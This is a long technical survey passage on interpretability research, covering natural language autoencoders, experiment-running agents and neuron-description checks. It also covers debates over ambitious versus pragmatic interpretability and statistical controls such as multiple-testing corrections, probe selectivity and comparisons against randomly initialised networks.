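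*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports evidence of both problems. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made a clear difference to the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations left the reconstruction score largely intact, but masking their content words ruined it, so the score depended mostly on the gist. In artificial settings where Dingeto knew every fact, all five standard training runs produced private codes that a separately trained reconstructor could not use.

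Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But a French translation would still name the wrong king, so these tests can't rule out the kind of code Dingeto found.

Two autoencoders can also reconstruct about equally well even when one gives much less plausible explanations than the other. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites this result from a study by Zhang and Turner, who started training from different initial explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that plausibility fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning when the initial explanations were plausible, and rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent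 when they were implausible. A language model judged plausibility, and the absolute figures depend on how strict the judgements were.

Lek and colleagues checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. More than 75 per cent of the claims in the explanations contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One source sentence gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A Qwen explanation correctly described a sentence about somebody's real name but offered three wrong names. Even so, a separate model that read only the explanations could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Some unsupported claims may also be true of the model being explained, since the source text does not state what that model predicts will come next. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became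 more common as reconstruction improved, which did not happen in Anthropic's results.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. With no explanation, the reconstructor's best guess has an average squared error of 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average stays at 2 because guessing "right" gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" helps by ruling out up. In three models, this method kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

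A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added such a reward for the last 50 training steps, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. A judge can check claims only against the text, so this reward does not directly test claims about what the model is thinking.

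Their results also show why researchers keep using such an unreliable tool. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself. The explanations evidently brought out information that the model had but did not use well when guessing from the essay.

### Agents that run experiments

An agent can check an explanation by changing something and measuring the result. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model and investigates it by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in which a function called randomNum(max, min) was given 10 and 2. The function returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the parameter names had misled the model, so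 it renamed them a and b. Gemma's wrong answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 1 out of 30. Karvonen and colleagues treat only these measured changes as established, because the agent's wider explanation could still be incomplete or partly wrong.

They then used such experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor model took a conversation and a proposed edit as input and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). The natural language explanations usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered.

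The CHIVE result is compatible with the success in the Opus 4.6 audit, because the explanations in the audit suggested an idea nobody had thought of, whereas in the CHIVE test somebody else had already chosen the edit. But the CHIVE result is a good reason not to treat an explanation of an activation as an explanation of why the model did something.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, replace the trained explainer with a search. Their agent, HARP, has a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text around its token. Given an unknown activation, the agent retrieves similar ones, reads their texts and guesses a common theme, such as music. It averages the activations that fit the theme to get a direction u of length 1, which can also serve as a probe for the concept, and removes that direction from the original activation a:

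a′ = a − (u · a)u

For example, if a is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then a′ is (0, 4). The agent searches again with a′ and accepts the concept only if the theme has disappeared from the new results. It then looks for the next theme. The agent never sees the text that produced the activation, so it can't simply summarise that text.

HARP found more of the main concepts in a passage than a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle did. One of the two datasets consisted of summaries of congressional bills, and HARP did well on it only after the researchers added legal documents to the database. They reasonably present the ability to add documents as an advantage, but the other methods had no equivalent adjustment.

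The check on each concept is also weaker than it looks. The agent builds the direction from the retrieved activations, so removing that direction will usually push those activations down the list, whether or not the agent has described their theme correctly. A useful control would remove the average of a random selection of equally similar activations. If the theme disappears just as often, its disappearance is little evidence for the agent's guess.

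Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test descriptions of neurons in image classifiers on new pictures. They first select neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to most. For each neuron, they group the images that excite it most, and a model that compares pictures with words proposes concepts for each group. An image generator then draws new pictures of each concept, and the researchers measure how often the neuron responds strongly to them. For one neuron, the original photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron responded strongly to 98% of the new pictures of curly coats but only 26% of those of beards, which suggests that the beards appeared in the original photographs by coincidence.

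In one classifier, the researchers' descriptions had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier method. Part of this lead may be because the researchers left out neurons without a clear preference and rejected descriptions that failed the same test. Descriptions that are too narrow can also score well. If a neuron responds to all dogs, the description "curly-coated dogs" would pass, so the researchers would also need to test pictures of dogs with smooth coats.

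Other agents run the process in a loop. In *LINE* (2026), a language model is given the concepts that have activated a neuron most so far, proposes a new one, and receives a score based on the neuron's response to generated pictures. This lets it find concepts that are not on any list. But after many attempts, some concept may score well by chance, so the top-scoring concept should be tested on new pictures.

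In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent propose competing explanations and write prompts, including controls, to test them. *SAGE* (2026) uses a similar loop to explain autoencoder features. Both papers report better explanations than a single attempt produces. Requiring the agent to name a rival explanation is a good safeguard, as long as the rival is plausible.

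### Where to start

Researchers disagree about what these tools should aim for. Leo Gao, who worked with Bills on the GPT-2 neurons, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should try to understand networks fully. Gao likens full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about, and likens other approaches to printing a few values at a time. Knowledge of why a method works should also carry over better to future models.

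Gao thinks the field can measure progress towards this goal, for example by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from explanations and checking whether the model still works. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Gao's team trains new models with very few connections, in which half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour. Gao expects that the techniques could extend to existing models.

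One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. The reader also argued that if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable, it is unclear how this programme differs from a pragmatic one.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team now prefers to start from a concrete safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods before inventing new ones. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The team still allows curiosity-driven work, but recommends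 a time limit and a practical task at the end to check the findings. A commenter replied that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton having to justify mechanics in advance.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both posts, proposes training AI assistants to understand other models. The assistants would train on tasks they can do well only by learning about a model's internal structure, such as predicting the results of interventions. The post's example is the system in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder that sees only this list answers questions about the model's behaviour. People can inspect the list, and the assistant should improve with more data and computing power.

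Natural language autoencoders also train an explainer end to end, but rewarding reconstruction produced informative text with many false details. Rewarding predictions of behaviour avoids some of these errors, because researchers can check each prediction. But a decoder could still predict correctly from a list of concepts whose labels are wrong, so researchers would have to test the labels separately.

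Karvonen and colleagues provide some evidence about which training tasks work. They used the results of CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source, and on a separate test with misleading hints. Training models to write open-ended explanations instead produced weaker and more mixed results.

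## Findings that also appear in random networks

Ordinary statistical analysis, like language models, can produce convincing explanations that turn out to be wrong. In a well-known example from neuroscience in 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis of the scans, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations.

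*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result with BERT, an early transformer language model. The researchers gave all its weights random values, so the network had learned nothing. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence at each layer, and found the main directions along which these averages varied. Some of the directions correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

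### Six hundred tests

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If someone tests 600 directions that have nothing to do with sentiment, about 30 will still look significant, because 5 per cent of 600 is 30. If the tests are independent, the probability of no false alarms is less than one in a trillion.

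The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5 per cent, but such a strict threshold also misses real effects. If ten of the 600 directions really were related to sentiment, each with a p-value of 0.0005, the correction would miss all ten.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with a threshold of 0.05 × k/600, and accepts everything up to the last one at or below its threshold. The tenth p-value only has to be below 0.0008, so all ten real effects pass. This method limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, rather than the chance of having any.

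| Rule | Real effects found | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | about 30 |
| Bonferroni | 0 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 10 | about 0.5 |

The salmon's apparent responses came from an analysis that did not correct for the number of tests, and the correlations in the untrained BERT would probably also disappear after that correction. The probe is a harder problem because its accuracy is not due to chance. Even in a random network, "awful" and "wonderful" have different vectors, so the average of a sentence's vectors depends on which words it contains. The activations therefore carry information about sentiment, and correcting for the number of tests would not prevent a researcher from wrongly concluding that the network had learned to represent it.

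### Maps and probes

Leavitt and Morcos's criticism of saliency maps drew on earlier tests of this kind. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, did not change even when every weight was random. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the score, did change.

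Two other methods gave a mixed result. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after much of the network had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the photograph stays visible whatever the network does. But the maps also give each pixel a positive or negative sign, and somebody who only looked at them would have missed that the signed values stopped matching the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

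In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. If a saliency map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be showing what connects the scan to the diagnosis. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits in networks trained on shuffled labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified change when the weights are randomised, but notes that such results can depend on how the randomisation is done.

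A probe may score well because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the assignments. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

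| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change the conclusion about a network. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's probes were more accurate just because that layer makes words easier to identify.

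That explanation also suggests a weakness in control tasks. A probe can look up a word's random label only if the activations reveal the word, so its score depends partly on the network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method that had looked selective on other evidence scored 74 per cent on random labels. The paper then questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task.

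### The many meanings of neuron 221

A pattern can mislead even when the network is fully trained. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions asked what particular songs mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

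To check that they were not imagining patterns, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or randomly chosen ones. They also included the top sentences for random directions in BERT's activations. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and only 14 per cent of the randomly chosen sets, so the patterns were real. But they also saw one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions. By this measure, neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

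Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to the layout of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. Some neurons did track particular words steadily, though such trends often held in only one dataset. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their random directions are also a useful control for the neuron descriptions that language models now write.

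### Features of an untrained transformer

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained embeddings (the table of starting vectors for tokens). As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

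A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, the language model used it to predict whether the marked tokens in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the scores distinguished the two less well at larger scale.

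Most features in the random networks fired on one token or a handful, in early and late layers alike, whereas features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that fires only on "however" is easy to describe and gets an excellent score. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

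Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders recover few of the true features in artificial data, also tested partly random autoencoders on a trained language model. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only slightly. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when single features served as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

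However, the version with slightly movable directions is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the starting one. Unrelated directions in a space this large have similarities close to zero, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. The result is still a serious problem for the usual scores, because they change little under a restriction that should matter.

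### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Intervening on a network is supposed to give stronger evidence than describing its activations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether intervening leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These methods have different intermediate steps, so a mechanistic explanation should show which one the network uses.

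The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also worked top-down, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

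Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because this left the network less spare capacity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so few tests can rule out a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also tried a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers, but those layers were as small as the XOR network. It is therefore unclear how bad the problem is in a language model, where nobody can list all the circuits. The problem is not limited to logic gates, since there are also rival accounts of group multiplication, one with matrices and one with cosets.

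*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies the most extreme form of this argument to causal abstraction, a formal way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. To test for one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, the researcher first trains a map that translates the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

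Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations, which assumes that variables lie along directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match a network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and set new activations that make the rest of the network produce the required output.

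This also happened in practice. In one task, a model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, found a mango, and should then complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights, and its predictions about interventions were right 100 per cent of the time, even though the models could not do the task. When the matching was restricted to rotations, it came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. The results of such studies therefore depend heavily on the restriction to directions, which is an assumption about how networks store information that the test itself cannot check.

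### Four kinds of failure

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility. The examples below come from this section and from the work on Othello-GPT.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or random seed, or on uncorrected tests | Correlations with sentiment in the untrained BERT |
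| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen form fits badly | Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The 85 circuits for XOR |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Treating a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network computes sentiment |

Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with null models deal with much of the mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem and attributes it to underspecification and overdetermination.

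Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, such as probes. Suppose nearly every negative review in a dataset contains both "boring" and "waste". A probe that relies on the first word and a probe that relies on the second will do equally well, but they will disagree about a review with only one of the words. The data do not determine which probe is right. Restricting the allowed explanations, for example to simple probes, reduces this problem.

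Overdetermination occurs when a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. For example, a network might copy its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and output 1 if either neuron is 1. The output always equals X. A researcher who removes either neuron finds that the other reproduces the behaviour alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help the researcher choose between them, because the two are the same size. The table shows what happens when the researcher also sets one neuron to 1 while the input is 0.

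| Circuit | Normal output | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | X | 1 | 1 |
| A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network in every column, so the remedy for overdetermination is to test more interventions. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large model the backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them.

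### Results against random networks

The most direct safeguard is to run the whole analysis on many null models and count how many do as well as the real network:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of null models. If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 0.0099. The number of random networks also limits how many tests a researcher can correct for. Passing the Bonferroni threshold in the example with 600 directions would take at least 11,999 random networks. Comparing the best of the 600 results in the real network with the best of the 600 in each random one requires far fewer random networks, because it turns the whole search into a single test.

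"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" applies the formula to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each.

| Task | Model | Layers significantly better than the null models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, so the conclusion depended on whether BERT was compared with guessing or with random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences, with the activations averaged over each sentence, may be too weak to confirm a real difference. But reporting only the comparison with guessing would have led to a much stronger conclusion than the evidence supported.

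In the test on places, the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings of the place names, though the final layers clearly added something.

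Each null model tests something different. Randomising all the weights shows what training adds, and randomising all but the embeddings shows what the later layers add. A partly trained network shows what the rest of training adds, and shuffled labels show whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for this reason. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control measures how well probes can do this, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, so they detected more than position.

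Testing on held-out data is also necessary, but it helps only if the new data differ in a way that could expose a wrong explanation. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they had not used to train their maps, and the random models still passed. Held-out Quora questions would also have confirmed the wrong meaning of neuron 221, which a page of a novel would have refuted. Researchers can also repeat an analysis with other random seeds and samples and report how much the explanation varies. If several explanations survive, they should report all of them instead of only the one their method happened to return.

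*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Of six published circuits, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met these requirements, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

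Redundancy may be one reason for the weaker results. In the two-neuron example, A alone preserves the behaviour, but the behaviour isn't localised there because removing A changes nothing. A and B together pass the removal test but fail the last test, because either neuron could be left out. So even a completely correct description of a network with backup pathways can fail at least one of the three requirements.

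### Replies

Heap and colleagues point out that language is already sparse, in that any given concept appears in only a few texts, and that random layers may largely preserve or even strengthen this structure. Single-word features that an autoencoder finds in a random transformer could therefore be an accurate description of that network. They also mention earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders were much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the input the way word meanings are. On this view, the mistake is to treat every describable feature as something the network learned.

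Some researchers also deny that an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar dispute about patching a chosen direction. Critics showed that the patch can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs do not use, so the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied that the explanation still let them predict and control the model.

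This defence works for claims about control but not for claims about mechanism. Someone trying to stop a model from giving malicious answers may not care which of two equivalent circuits they edit. The difference matters for predicting whether the model will behave the same way in an unfamiliar situation, because two explanations that fit every test so far may give different predictions there. Claims of usefulness also need null models. If steering along a carefully chosen direction changes a model's behaviour, steering by the same amount along random directions shows how much of the change is due to the choice of direction.

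"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" does not demand tests for work meant to generate hypotheses, which includes much of the browsing at the start of bottom-up research. For example, a researcher who notices that a neuron fires on every other move can ask why without first computing a p-value. But it helps to record how many neurons they looked at before finding it, because anyone who later tests the hunch needs that number to correct for the search.
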